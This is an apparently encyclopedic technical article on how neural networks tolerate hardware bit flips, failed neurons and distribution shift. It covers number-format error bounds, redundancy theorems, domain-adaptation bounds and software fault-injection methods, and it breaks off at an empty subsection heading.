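# Fault tolerance of neural networks to hardware faults and unexpected environmental conditions

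## What hardware faults and environmental shifts do to a network

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable constants, called weights. Training makes repeated small corrections to the weights until the network's outputs fit the example data. Fault tolerance is a system's ability to keep working when part of it breaks. In a neural network, the parts that break are the physical memory cells that hold the weights and the circuits that multiply and add. A network can also fail when all its circuits work, because the inputs it receives in use differ from its training data, as when a camera is in fog. In either case, the network usually still produces an answer, with no sign that anything is wrong.

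Interest in the subject comes largely from machines that can hurt people. Ruospo, Sanchez and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on Deep Learning Resilience Assessment Methodologies*, list avionics, robotics, medical imaging and cars. They also repeat a common argument that networks are naturally tolerant because they spread a computation over many neurons (the basic units, each of which adds up weighted inputs) and have more neurons than they need. El Mhamdi and Guerraoui (2017), in *When Neurons Fail*, note that if a network gives the same result after losing some neurons, its designers could have left those neurons out. But designers almost never know the smallest network that would do the job, they explain, so they build a larger one, and the surplus neurons absorb the failures. In practice, the main worry is whether engineers can make a network withstand faults and unfamiliar inputs without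 lowering its clean accuracy, which is its accuracy on ordinary test inputs with no fault present.

### A classifier as a function of inputs and weights

Take a classifier, a network that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, and write it as $f(x; w)$. Here $x$ is the input, for instance the pixel values of an image, and $w$ stands for all the weights. The output is a list of scores, one per class, and the class with the highest score is the prediction. The calculation runs in layers. In the notation of El-Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues (2019), in *The Probabilistic Fault Tolerance of Neural Networks in the Continuous Limit*, layer $l$ computes

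$$z_l = W_l\, y_{l-1} + b_l, \qquad y_l = \varphi(z_l)$$

where $y_0$ is the input $x$, $W_l$ is the layer's table of weights, $b_l$ is a list of added constants, and $\varphi$ is a simple nonlinear function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. The intermediate values $y_l$ are the activations.

A hardware fault changes the weights, or it changes an activation partway through the calculation. El-Mhamdi and colleagues write damaged weights as $W + U$, where $U$ is a random error. A dead neuron is the special case in which $U$ cancels that neuron's weights. In a distribution shift, the trained weights stay the same and the arithmetic is correct, but the input $x$ comes from a different population. A shift affects many inputs, such as a winter of snowy photographs, rather than a single odd one.

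A small example shows the difference between hardware faults and environmental shifts. Suppose the last layer of a driving classifier receives two activations, 2.0 and 1.0, from an image of a person in the road. The weights are 0.5 and 0.3 for "pedestrian" and 0.2 and 0.6 for "empty road". The pedestrian score is 0.5 × 2.0 + 0.3 × 1.0 = 1.3 and the empty-road score is 1.0, so the prediction is correct. If a fault flips the sign of the weight 0.3, the pedestrian score drops to 0.7 and the prediction becomes "empty road". If the weights are intact but a broken circuit delivers 0 instead of the activation 2.0, the scores become 0.3 and 0.6, and the prediction is wrong again. If the hardware works but fog in the image reduces the first activation to 0.8, the scores are 0.70 and 0.76, so the network predicts "empty road" even though it has no fault.

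### From fault to error to wrong classification

Writers on this subject use "fault" for several things. Here, a fault is a physical event or defect, such as a particle striking a memory cell. An error is the wrong value that results, such as a stored bit that changes from 0 to 1 (a bit flip). The network then uses the wrong value in a multiplication, adds the product to a sum, and passes the wrong sum to later layers.

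The error may stop there. If $\varphi$ replaces negative numbers with zero, a sum that comes out as −50 instead of −2 still becomes zero. An error that reaches the final scores changes the prediction only if it gives a different class the highest score. In the toy case, flipping the sign of the empty-road weight 0.2 lowers that score from 1.0 to 0.2. This change of 0.8 is larger than the 0.6 that caused a miss above, but the prediction stays right because the error happens to favour the correct class. A wrong result that gets through without the hardware reporting an error is called a silent data corruption.

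*Resilience of Deep Learning applications* (2024), a systematic review of 220 articles, separates the fault model (what happens physically) from the error model (which value ends up wrong), and notes that studies of whole networks tend to merge the two. Fault injection is the deliberate introduction of faults or errors to measure their effect. Ruospo and colleagues report that researchers most often inject faults in software, using a model of the network that leaves out the chip. Such an experiment measures how often an error leads to a wrong classification, but not how often a physical fault causes that error, which depends on the hardware.

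Faults also differ in how long they last. A transient fault, usually modeled as a bit flip, leaves the circuit undamaged, though the wrong value may stay in memory until something overwrites it. The usual model of a permanent fault is the stuck-at fault, in which a bit always reads as 0 (or always as 1) whatever the system writes to it. A bit stuck at 0 causes no error while the correct value is 0, so the effects of even a permanent fault can come and go as the data change.

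El-Mhamdi and colleagues also consider intermittent faults, which recur in the same component. For permanent faults, the average error is taken over many copies of a chip, some of which are always wrong, while for intermittent faults it is taken over repeated runs of one chip that is sometimes wrong. The average can be the same in both cases, so it does not reveal whether some chips are always wrong.

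### Weight errors and activation errors

Large networks run on accelerators, chips built for matrix arithmetic, such as graphics processors (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). According to Google Cloud's *TPU architecture*, a TPU holds its data in high-bandwidth memory and loads the weights from there into a matrix unit, a grid of directly connected multiply-accumulators. The older TPU v3 has two 128-by-128 grids per processor. Each multiply-accumulator multiplies a weight by an activation and adds the product to a running sum that moves through the grid. The finished sums are the term $W_l\, y_{l-1}$ in the equation above.

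A fault can strike the stored weights, the small buffers that hold values in transit, or the multipliers. A grid of multipliers reuses each one for many neurons, because a network needs far more multiplications than the grid has multipliers. Ruospo and colleagues point out that one faulty processing element therefore produces many faulty neurons. El Mhamdi and Guerraoui instead assume that each neuron fails independently, either by sending nothing or by sending an arbitrary value. This assumption suits neuromorphic chips, where each neuron is a separate physical component, better than it suits a TPU.

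Engineers commonly classify the resulting errors by location, separating those in stored weights from those in inputs and activations. *AFarePart* (2025), which presents a method for dividing a network among small accelerators, lists memory corruption and transmission noise among the causes of bit flips in weights. For bit flips in inputs and activations, it lists noisy interconnects, voltage dips and electromagnetic interference. A weight error affects every later input until the system reloads the weights, while an activation error usually lasts only for the current input. An error and the fault that caused it can also differ in duration. A transient fault in memory can leave a lasting weight error, and a permanently broken multiplier can produce new activation errors on input after input.

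This distinction is slightly less sharp in language models. They generate text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next. *Understanding LLM Hallucinations Caused by Soft Errors* (2026) notes that an error at a single step can therefore grow over the rest of the text (a "soft error" is the result of a transient fault). A language model also stores intermediate results from the prompt and reuses them for every new token, so an activation error in those results can last for the whole answer, as Huang, Di and Li explain in *Not All Errors Are Equal* (2026). Weight errors still did more damage in their tests with long answers. On one set of programming problems, average accuracy fell from 42.4% to 40.2% with a single activation flip while the model processed the prompt, and to 38.2% with a single weight flip.

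### What one flipped bit does to a number

How wrong a value becomes depends on the number format and on which bit flips. The 32-bit floating-point format (FP32) represents an ordinary number as

$$(-1)^s \times 2^{e-127} \times 1.m$$

with one sign bit $s$, eight exponent bits $e$ and 23 fraction bits $m$. For 0.5 the stored exponent is 126, which is 01111110 in binary. Flip the top exponent bit and it reads 11111110, or 254, so the number is now $2^{127}$, about $1.7 \times 10^{38}$. Flip the last fraction bit instead and 0.5 changes by $2^{-24}$, about 0.00000006. The two errors differ by a factor of roughly $10^{45}$, and each comes from one wrong bit.

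Ko, Yeon and colleagues (2026), in *RangeGuard*, use the same exponent flip to illustrate BF16, a 16-bit format that keeps FP32's exponent range and shortens the fraction. They also derive general limits. A flipped sign bit produces an error of twice the value. A single flipped fraction bit changes the value by at most half. A flip in exponent bit $p$, counting from 0 at the low end, multiplies the value by $2^{2^p}$ if the bit goes from 0 to 1, and divides it by the same factor if the bit goes from 1 to 0. Division is comparatively mild, since it pushes the value towards zero and the error never exceeds the original value. Unfortunately the top exponent bit is 0 in every number smaller than 2 in magnitude. Trained weights are mostly smaller than that, so for a typical weight this particular flip goes the bad way. (For a number from 1 up to 2 it gives infinity or "not a number", a code for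 an undefined result.)

Many systems convert a trained network to 8-bit integers (INT8) to save memory and energy. This also limits how far a single bit flip can move a stored weight. The stored integer runs from −128 to 127, and a scale factor sets the size of each step. The worst case is a flip in the sign bit, which moves the weight by 128 steps. This is a serious error, about as large as the largest weight the format can hold. Flips in the running sums can cause much larger errors, because a common design keeps these sums in 32-bit integers, where a high bit counts for more than a billion units.

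The same exercise in several formats, starting each time from 0.5:

| Format | Sign / exponent / fraction bits | 0.5 after the worst single flip | Change from flipping the last bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 1 / 8 / 23 | 1.7 × 10³⁸ | 0.00000006 |
| BF16 | 1 / 8 / 7 | 1.7 × 10³⁸ | 0.004 |
| FP16 | 1 / 5 / 10 | 32,768 | 0.0005 |
| FP8 (4-bit exponent) | 1 / 4 / 3 | 128 | 0.06 |
| INT8 (one step = 1/128) | none | −0.5 | 0.008 |

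If the exponent flip hits the toy classifier's pedestrian weight of 0.5, the product of that weight and the activation 2.0 is too large for FP32 and becomes infinity. The classifier still correctly predicts "pedestrian" for this image, so a test on this image alone would miss the error. But it will also predict "pedestrian" for practically every image of an empty road in which the first activation is above zero.

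Since position matters this much, two experiments that both report "weight faults" can differ greatly in severity. *AFarePart* concentrates on the least significant bits of integer weights, while Ko and colleagues flip bits at all positions of BF16 numbers. Researchers often state severity as a bit error rate, the probability that any one stored bit is wrong, but the same rate produces more wrong bits in a larger network. At a rate of $10^{-10}$ and 16 bits per weight, ResNet-50, an image classifier with about 26 million weights, has 0.04 wrong bits on average, so most copies have none, while a language model with 8 billion weights has about 13.

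### Two senses of "environmental conditions"

The phrase "environmental conditions" means different things in work on hardware faults and work on environmental shifts. To a hardware engineer, it means heat, radiation and supply voltage, which cause faults. *Understanding LLM Hallucinations Caused by Soft Errors* cites earlier findings that lowering the supply voltage to save energy can significantly raise the bit error rate in on-chip memory and arithmetic units. *Long-Term and Short-Term Transistor Aging in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) cites earlier work showing that variations in voltage and temperature also cause timing errors in adders and multipliers, where the clock samples the circuit's output before it has settled. In the notation above, these conditions act on $w$ and on the activations.

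To someone who trains networks, "unexpected environmental conditions" is more likely to mean fog, a new model of camera, or a hospital whose scanner produces slightly different images. These change the network's input, $x$. Research on such changes overlaps surprisingly little with research on hardware faults. *Resilience of Deep Learning applications* lists input data, software and hardware as possible sources of failure, but covers only hardware, on the stated assumption that the input data are genuine.

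Some cases are hard to classify as either a hardware fault or an environmental shift. Dead pixels in a camera sensor are a hardware defect, but they change only the input $x$ and leave the network's weights and arithmetic intact. A bit flip in the buffer that holds an image also changes $x$, yet *AFarePart* counts it as a hardware fault, which is reasonable because it comes from the accelerator and may not recur. In practice, the classification depends on the remedy. Running the same network on a second chip can expose a calculation error, because the two answers will probably differ, but it doesn't help in fog, where both chips give the same wrong answer.

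### How to state tolerance

Duddu, Rao and Balas (2019), in *Towards Enhancing Fault Tolerance in Neural Networks*, take over from earlier work a definition that compares the damaged network with the sound one. Write $\tilde f$ for the network with faults. It is $\varepsilon$-fault tolerant if

$$\lVert f(x; w) - \tilde f(x; w) \rVert \le \varepsilon$$

for inputs $x$ from the data set, where the bars measure the distance between the two outputs. With $\varepsilon = 0$ the faults have no effect on the output at all. For a classifier there is a simple link to the prediction. If no score moves by more than $\varepsilon$, and the top score leads the runner-up by more than $2\varepsilon$, the predicted class cannot change. The toy classifier leads by 0.3, so it is safe against any fault that moves each score by less than 0.15. The condition is sufficient without being necessary, as the harmless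 0.8 change to the empty-road score showed.

El Mhamdi and Guerraoui instead measure error relative to the true function that the network approximates. The sound network lies within a distance $\varepsilon'$ of this function and the damaged network must stay within a larger distance $\varepsilon$, so faults may use up the difference $\varepsilon - \varepsilon'$. An inaccurate network thus has less room for faults, whereas a comparison with the sound network does not depend on how accurate that network was. Their requirement must also hold for every possible choice of a given number of failing neurons, including the most damaging one. El-Mhamdi and colleagues relax this requirement for random faults. They call a network $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-fault tolerant if the faults add $\varepsilon$ or more to its loss (the penalty for wrong outputs that training minimises) with probability at most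 $\delta$.

These definitions are of little use for distribution shift. Fog doesn't change the network, so its distance from the fault-free network is zero even though most of its answers may be wrong. Measuring the effect of a shift requires collecting shifted inputs with correct labels and counting the network's mistakes.

When some loss is unavoidable, engineers hope for graceful degradation, in which accuracy falls gradually as the disturbance grows. Average accuracy can falsely suggest this pattern. At a bit error rate of $10^{-8}$, Ko and colleagues found that most damaged copies of ResNet-50 stayed reasonably accurate while some fell to nearly zero accuracy. The mean falls smoothly as more copies collapse, even though no single copy degrades gracefully.

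Accuracy under disturbance also means little without the clean accuracy next to it. A classifier that ignores its weights and gives the same answer to every input is useless, but no weight error can change its output, so it passes the comparison with the sound network at $\varepsilon = 0$. Something similar happens in real tests. When Huang and colleagues flipped an activation bit during generation of the first token, average accuracy fell from 83.7% to 79.5% on yes-or-no questions in English, but only from 55.7% to 54.4% on two-way questions in languages such as Estonian and Haitian Creole. The second drop was smaller because the models were already close to guessing, not because they were more robust in those languages.

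The size of an accuracy drop can also mislead. Ruospo and colleagues ask whether a classifier that falls from 90% to 88% accuracy because of a fault is still acceptable. The two figures aren't enough to decide, because the fault may have spoiled 2% of the answers, or it may have spoiled 6% and accidentally corrected 4%. Researchers can distinguish these cases by comparing each prediction with that of a fault-free run, which they call the golden run.

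The choice between two networks depends on how often the disturbance occurs. If a protective training method lowers clean accuracy by one point but raises accuracy under a fault by fifty points, it improves average accuracy only when a fault is present for more than about 2% of inputs (1 in 51). A device with a permanently broken multiplier can easily exceed that threshold. A server that suffers one bit flip every two months and reloads its weights every hour falls far below it. However, average accuracy is a poor guide where one mistake can kill someone. The same calculation applies to fog, with the share of foggy days in place of the fault rate, and it requires accuracy figures both with and without the disturbance.

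## Mathematical limits on the damage a network can absorb

The toy classifier is small enough to recompute after every possible fault, but a network with 26 million weights has far too many possible combinations of faults. Theorists therefore look for formulas that use a few properties of the network to predict the damage or calculate an upper limit on it. Each formula relies on assumptions about the size and distribution of the errors, and real faults often violate those assumptions.

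### Small weight changes and curvature

Let $L(w)$ be the loss averaged over the training data, and suppose a fault changes the weights from $w$ to $w + d$. If $d$ is small and the loss is smooth, a Taylor expansion gives

$$L(w+d) \approx L(w) + g^{\top} d + \tfrac{1}{2}\, d^{\top} H d$$

Here $g$ is the gradient, which gives the slope of the loss with respect to each weight, and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how those slopes change as the weights move. Training pushes the average gradient close to zero, so the damage from a small weight change in a well-trained network comes mostly from the curvature term, which contains $H$.

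Now let the changes be random noise, independent from weight to weight, with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$. The gradient term then averages to zero. The curvature term is a sum of products $H_{ij} d_i d_j$. Products of two different errors average to zero, while each $d_i^2$ averages to $\sigma^2$, so only the diagonal of $H$ remains:

$$\mathbb{E}[L(w+d)] \approx L(w) + \frac{\sigma^2}{2}\,\mathrm{trace}(H)$$

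The trace, the sum of the diagonal entries, is small at a flat minimum, where the loss rises slowly as the weights move away. If two networks have the same loss but traces of 10 and 1,000, noise with $\sigma = 0.01$ raises the first network's loss by 0.0005 and the second's by 0.05. Good performance on ordinary test data does not prove that a minimum is flat, and El-Mhamdi and colleagues mention earlier evidence that networks which generalise well sometimes tolerate faults badly.

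The trace can be misleading if the noise depends on the size of the weights. Many networks use the ReLU activation, which replaces negative numbers with zero. In such a network, multiplying one layer's weights and added constants by 10 and dividing the next layer's weights by 10 changes the trace but none of the network's outputs. Errors in floating-point weights are usually proportional to the weight itself. If the error in $w_i$ has standard deviation $c\,|w_i|$, the expected rise in loss is $\frac{c^2}{2}\sum_i w_i^2 H_{ii}$. This sum stays the same under the rescaling, so it is probably the better measure of flatness for floating-point hardware.

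The formula also gives only an average. If the loss curves in only one of a million directions, an error in that direction does a million times as much damage as random noise of the same total size does on average.

### The effect of one flipped bit

A single flip changes one weight $w_i$ by a step $\Delta_i$, which the storage format determines. To first order,

$$\text{change in loss} \approx g_i\,\Delta_i, \qquad \text{size of the change} \approx |g_i|\,|\Delta_i|$$

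In an 8-bit integer format with steps of $s$, flipping any bit $k$ except the sign bit moves the weight by $2^k s$. With $s = 1/128$, flipping bit 3 moves it by 0.0625. If the slope of the loss with respect to this weight is 0.2 for an image, the loss on that image changes by about 0.0125, up or down depending on the direction of the flip. The slope should come from individual images, because the average slope in a trained network is near zero and using it would make the predicted damage almost zero. For the average loss, the second-order term $\frac{1}{2}H_{ii}\Delta_i^2$ matters more.

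This approximation fails for exponent flips because the slope at the original weight does not indicate the loss at a weight $10^{38}$ away. The approximation can overestimate or underestimate the damage. For example, suppose a unit has one input of 1, and an exponent flip changes its weight from 0.5 to $1.7 \times 10^{38}$. If the unit has a sigmoid activation, an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, its slope at 0.5 is about 0.235, so the formula predicts a change in output of $4 \times 10^{37}$. The output actually rises only from 0.62 to 1. If the unit instead has a ReLU activation and an added constant of −2, its sum before the flip is −1.5. Its output and slope are then both zero, so the formula predicts no damage, but after the flip the unit sends $1.7 \times 10^{38}$ to the next layer.

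Adding the curvature term doesn't help, because curvature also describes the function only near the original weights, and the term multiplies it by the square of a very large step. The formula is therefore reasonable for flips in low-order bits but doubtful for an INT8 sign flip. For exponent bits, researchers have to run the damaged network and measure the effect.

### Splitting one unit into many

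Redundancy can reduce the damage without changing what the healthy network computes. A hidden unit with outgoing weight $w$ can be replaced with $N$ identical copies, each with outgoing weight $w/N$. Together the copies send the same total as before, but if one stops transmitting, the next layer loses only $1/N$ of the contribution.

In the toy classifier, losing the activation 2.0 turned "pedestrian" into "empty road". If that unit is split into ten copies, each adds 0.1 to the pedestrian score and 0.04 to the empty-road score. With one copy dead, the scores are 1.2 and 0.96, and the prediction is still right. Each dead copy reduces the pedestrian score's lead by 0.06, so the prediction stays right with up to four dead copies, and the scores tie at five.

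Splitting a unit into copies works because a dead unit sends zero. Clay and Sequin (1991), in *Limiting fault-induced output errors in ANNs*, point out that a broken unit in analog hardware may instead stick at one of the supply voltages, which can do much more harm. They propose using many more hidden units and limiting how much each can contribute. The limit is necessary because splitting alone does not protect against a flipped exponent bit in a copy's outgoing weight. Such a flip can turn a weight of 0.05 into $1.7 \times 10^{37}$. The error is a tenth of what it would be without splitting but just as ruinous, and ten copies have ten times as many weights in which such a flip can occur.

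Phatak and Koren (1995), in *Complete and partial fault tolerance of feedforward neural nets*, studied replication for permanent stuck-at faults. They found that a network needs at least threefold redundancy to tolerate every possible single fault, and usually much more. Two copies of a unit are not enough if, for example, each sends +1 or −1 and the next unit uses only the sign of the sum. If one copy sticks at the wrong value, two copies add up to zero, while three still give the right sign. They also found that networks tolerate many single faults without replication, and that the first extra copy brings the largest improvement.

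Splitting a unit into $N$ copies can increase the noise in the next sum when every weight carries noise of a fixed size, as may happen on an analog chip. With noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ on each outgoing weight and an activation $y$, the noise variance in that sum rises from $\sigma^2 y^2$ to $N\sigma^2 y^2$. If the noise is proportional to the weight, as with floating-point fraction errors, the variance falls by a factor of $N$ instead.

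### Guarantees against failed neurons

El Mhamdi and Guerraoui turn the splitting argument into a general guarantee. Recall that the healthy network lies within $\varepsilon'$ of the true function and the damaged one must stay within $\varepsilon$. For one hidden layer whose activations lie between 0 and 1, the network tolerates any $N_{\text{fail}}$ dead neurons as long as

$$N_{\text{fail}} \le \frac{\varepsilon - \varepsilon'}{w_m}$$

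where $w_m$ is the largest outgoing weight. The proof is short. A dead neuron removes at most 1 times its weight from the output, so $N_{\text{fail}}$ of them remove at most $N_{\text{fail}}\, w_m$, and this must fit within the spare accuracy. With spare accuracy of 0.05 and a largest weight of 0.01, any five neurons can die. They call the bound tight, but their argument assumes an input on which the most heavily weighted neurons all send nearly 1 and the network's existing error points the same way. Many networks have no such input and tolerate more.

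In a deeper network, an error passes through every later layer. If $f_l$ of the $N_l$ neurons in layer $l$ fail, the output error is at most

$$\sum_{l=1}^{L} C f_l\, v_{L+1} \prod_{j=l+1}^{L} K\, v_j\, (N_j - f_j)$$

$K$ is the steepest slope of the activation function, $v_j$ is the largest weight entering layer $j$ (with the output counted as layer $L+1$), and $C$ limits the error one neuron can send. (The paper defines $C$ as a limit on the signal itself, which is slightly too small to bound the error, because a neuron that should send 1 but sends $-C$ is wrong by $C + 1$.) The network is safe if this total is below $\varepsilon - \varepsilon'$.

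The product makes the bound very sensitive to depth. With an ordinary sigmoid ($K = 1/4$), 100 neurons per layer and a largest weight of 0.2, each layer multiplies the possible error by about 5, so five layers multiply it by about 3,000. The actual damage is usually far smaller, because the calculation treats every weight as if it were the largest and assumes that all errors add up in the same direction. But the calculation requires only the network's weights and layout, so it can be done without test inputs or fault injection.

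El Mhamdi and Guerraoui also prove that if $C$ has no limit, no network tolerates even one neuron that sends arbitrary values. FP32's limit of about $3 \times 10^{38}$ is too large to help, so the guarantee is useful only if the hardware or software keeps activations within a much smaller range.

### Why exact assessment is intractable

Worst-case bounds are pessimistic, so one might prefer to compute the expected damage when each neuron fails independently with probability $p$. Computing it exactly by brute force requires running the network once for every pattern of failures. With 300 neurons there are $2^{300}$ patterns, about $2 \times 10^{90}$.

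El-Mhamdi and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-hard, so no shortcut is likely to work for all networks. A fast general method would also give fast solutions to a large family of problems that have no known fast solution. Their proof uses the subset-sum problem, which is to decide whether some of the whole numbers in a list add up to zero. They feed the numbers to a small network. One unit switches on if the sum is at least zero, another if it is at most zero, and a third only if both are on, so the output is 1 exactly when the sum is zero. A failed input drops its number from the sum.

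For the list 4, −1, −3, 7, the full sum is 7 and the output is 0. If the input carrying 7 fails, the rest sum to zero and the output becomes 1. One can therefore tell from the expected error whether any nonempty subset sums to zero. The sum is also zero when every input fails, but the probability of that case is known, so one can subtract its contribution. Multiplying the output by a huge constant makes even a rough estimate of the expected error good enough.

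This hardness matters less in practice because random sampling can estimate the average loss. If the loss always lies between −1 and 1, about 74,000 random fault trials estimate its average to within 0.01 with 95% confidence, whatever the size of the network. This follows from Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far a sample average strays from the true one. However, random trials are poor at finding rare disasters, which a safety case may depend on.

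### The continuous limit

To get a guarantee without testing every pattern of failures, El-Mhamdi and colleagues restrict the kinds of network and fault they consider. They assume that neurons fail independently, each with a probability of at most about one in a thousand, and that each layer has at least about a hundred neurons. Their most demanding assumption is the continuous limit, which requires neighbouring neurons to compute increasingly similar things as the layers get wider. The network then approaches a smooth function with bounded first and second derivatives, and no single neuron is indispensable.

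Let $a_i$ be the first-order change in the output when neuron $i$ of a layer dies. Under these assumptions, the output error $\Delta$ satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta] \approx p \sum_i a_i, \qquad \mathrm{Var}[\Delta] \approx p \sum_i a_i^2$$

In a layer of $n$ neurons, each $a_i$ is of order $1/n$. The sum of $n$ such terms doesn't shrink as the layer grows, but the sum of their squares shrinks like $1/n$, so adding neurons makes the damage more predictable without reducing its average. For example, a network that averages $n$ inputs, all equal to 1, loses a fraction $p$ of its output on average, whatever $n$ is, with a variance of about $p/n$. If the network instead copies one input and ignores the others, the variance is about $p$, and adding neurons doesn't reduce it.

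Computing both sums takes about as long as one ordinary run of the network. By Chebyshev's inequality, the probability that the loss exceeds its mean by $t$ is at most the variance divided by $t^2$. For the averaging network with $p = 0.001$ and $n = 1{,}000$, the mean loss of output is 0.001 and the variance is $10^{-6}$, so the probability of losing more than 0.005 is at most $10^{-6}/0.004^2$, or about 6%.

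Running several copies of the whole network and taking the median output lowers this probability quickly, because the median is bad only if at least half the copies are bad. Three copies reduce it from 6.25% to 1.1%, provided that they fail independently. Stricter requirements can take many more copies. On MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits, the paper's procedure called for 20 copies of a network with 500 neurons in its first layer to keep the rise in loss below 0.009 with a failure probability of one in 100,000.

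The guarantee does not cover ReLU networks, because the Taylor expansion fails at the function's sharp corner at zero. It also does not cover accelerators in which one broken multiplier damages many neurons at once. The formula may still be useful when its assumptions don't hold. In one test, the authors trained small networks with different rates of dropout, which randomly switches neurons off during training, and then made 5% of first-layer neurons fail, at least fifty times the rate the theory assumes. The variance formula ranked the networks by dropout rate with only 3.6% of pairs in the wrong order, compared with 24.8% or more for older bounds based on the size of the weights. The formula for the mean did badly, with 40.8% of pairs in the wrong order.

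### A bound for shifted inputs

Shifted inputs need a different kind of bound. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, start instead from two populations of inputs, the source $S$ used for training and the target $T$ met in use. For a classifier $h$ that chooses between two classes, let $e_S(h)$ and $e_T(h)$ be its error rates on each. Then

$$e_T(h) \le e_S(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}\, d(S,T) + \lambda$$

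The divergence $d(S,T)$ measures how much the rate of disagreement between two classifiers can differ between source inputs and target inputs. It is twice the largest difference for any pair in the set of classifiers under consideration. The last term, $\lambda$, is the lowest combined error on source and target that any single classifier in the set achieves.

The proof compares $h$ with that best joint classifier, $h^*$. On the target, $h$ can be wrong only where $h^*$ is wrong or where the two disagree. Their disagreement on the target exceeds their disagreement on the source by at most $\frac{1}{2}d(S,T)$, and on the source they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong. Adding these terms gives the bound. With 5% source error, a half-divergence of 0.10 and $\lambda = 0.04$, the target error is at most 19%.

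The two added terms are hard to know. Estimating the divergence requires images from the target but not their labels, while $\lambda$ also depends on the correct labels. A designer who doesn't know what conditions the network will meet has neither the images nor the labels. Even with plenty of target images, sampling error can make the bound uninformative. The bound's allowance for this error grows with the VC dimension, a measure of how many different labellings a set of classifiers can produce. For a VC dimension of 1,000, which is tiny for a neural network, and a million unlabelled images from each population, the allowance at 95% confidence is 0.68, which is higher than the 0.5 error rate of a coin toss.

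The bound can also be uninformative for flexible networks. Suppose the set includes one classifier that always answers "empty road" and another that answers "pedestrian" whenever it detects fog. They agree on every clear image and disagree on every foggy one, so the half-divergence is 1 and the bound permits any error rate. The network may still work in fog, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

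A small divergence doesn't guarantee a low target error either. Suppose the source inputs are at 0.02, 0.04, 0.06 and so on, all in class 1, and the target inputs are at 0.01, 0.03, 0.05 and so on, all in class 0. A single labelling rule covers both sets, and the divergence is small because a classifier that can only cut the line at one point can barely separate them. Yet the classifier that always answers 1 is perfect on the source and always wrong on the target. The bound reflects this with a $\lambda$ of nearly 1. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) includes a formal result of this kind, in which the target error exceeds one half with high probability despite a small divergence and an unchanged labelling rule.

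Methods that adapt a classifier to the target face the same difficulty. One approach gives more weight to training examples that resemble the target inputs. Ben-David, Lu and colleagues (2010) show in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* that this reweighting can greatly help on one task and badly hurt on another, even when the two look identical in the available data. Another approach trains the network to produce internal features that look alike for source and target. *On Learning Invariant Representations for Domain Adaptation* gives a counterexample showing that such features and low source error don't guarantee success on the target. More data does not always solve the problem either. Ben-David and Urner prove in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* that even under strong assumptions about the shift, the number of examples required can grow without limit as the number of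 possible inputs grows.

### Whether tolerance must cost clean accuracy

A designer can make a network tolerate any fixed number of failed neurons by adding neurons, provided that the failed neurons send bounded values. El Mhamdi and Guerraoui prove that for any required accuracy $\varepsilon$ and any better accuracy $\varepsilon'$, however close, some network achieves $\varepsilon'$ when healthy and keeps $\varepsilon$ after the failures. One method is to replace every hidden neuron with $m$ copies and divide the outgoing weights by $m$. The healthy network still computes the same function, but the bound on the damage falls by roughly a factor of $m$. If a fixed share of the neurons fails, however, adding neurons also adds failures, and the average damage remains.

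When the number of neurons is fixed, some loss of accuracy can be unavoidable. By definition, a network with the fewest neurons that can reach accuracy $\varepsilon$ can't keep that accuracy after losing one. For larger networks, there may be a choice between minima. Suppose one minimum has zero loss and a trace of 1,000, and another has a loss of 0.02 and a trace of 10. By the noise formula, the flatter minimum is better on average once $\sigma$ exceeds about 0.0064, but choosing it raises the clean loss by 0.02. None of the theorems here implies that a flat minimum must have a higher clean loss than a sharp one. Training methods that penalise curvature in effect rely on the existence of flat minima with low loss.

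For shifted inputs, every classifier in the set has $e_S(h) + e_T(h) \ge \lambda$ by the definition of $\lambda$. If $\lambda$ is 0.10 and the target error must not exceed 2%, the source error is at least 8%. $\lambda$ can be this large when the same image has different correct labels in the two populations, or when the network is too simple to handle both. Light fog need not cause either problem, because the correct label for a visible pedestrian doesn't change with the weather, and a large enough network may have a $\lambda$ close to zero.

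## Bit flips injected in software

The Taylor formulas cannot predict how a flipped exponent bit affects a network, so researchers inject faults in software and measure the effect. Based on these experiments, some researchers call networks naturally resilient, while others warn that a single wrong bit can ruin a network.

### How an injection experiment works

The experimenter first runs the undamaged network on a set of test inputs and stores the answers as the golden run. The experimenter then chooses a fault model, which specifies where errors occur, how many bits flip and which bit positions are eligible. A program picks a bit at random within those limits, flips it, repeats the test and compares the answers with the golden run. It then restores the bit and starts again with another.

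Activations exist only while the network is running, so software has to flip their bits during the run. Huang and colleagues wrote a tool for language models, LLMFI, that attaches functions to a model's layers. A function flips an activation bit by changing one of a layer's outputs just after the layer runs, and flips a weight bit just before the layer runs. Language models usually choose each token partly at random, which would make even two undamaged runs differ. LLMFI makes the model take the highest-scoring token every time, so that any difference comes from the flip.

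The precision of the result depends on the number of repeats. To estimate the share $p$ of flips that cause a failure to within a margin $e$, with 95% confidence, an experiment needs about

$$n = \frac{1.96^2\, p(1-p)}{e^2}$$

random flips. Since $p$ is unknown, experimenters often insert 0.5, which gives the largest $n$. Gutiérrez-Zaballa, Basterretxea and Echanobe (2024), in *Evaluating Single Event Upsets in Deep Neural Networks for Semantic Segmentation*, used a version of this formula with a margin of 2.5 percentage points, which gives 1,537. They made 1,550 flips in each of 100 groups of parameters in a U-Net, a network that assigns a class to every pixel of a road scene.

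A margin of 2.5 points is wide if the true failure rate is 1%. If 1% of flips are ruinous, a sample of 100 random flips will miss them all 37% of the time. The alternative is to flip every bit. Hong, Frigo and colleagues (2019), in *Terminal Brain Damage*, did this for eight small networks that classify handwritten digits. They calculated that testing every bit of VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million weights, would take 942 days, so they tested one bit position in a random sample of 20,000 of its weights.

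Studies also differ in what they count as a failure, so their failure rates can't be compared directly. In *Understanding Error Propagation in Deep-Learning Neural Networks Accelerators and Applications*, which describes experiments first published in 2017, Li, Hari and colleagues mainly counted cases in which a classifier's top class changed on one image. Hong and colleagues looked for flips that removed more than a tenth of the network's accuracy over a whole test set. *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors* (2026) counts any token that differs from the fault-free text, so a language model that writes "large" instead of "big" has failed.

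### What the method leaves out

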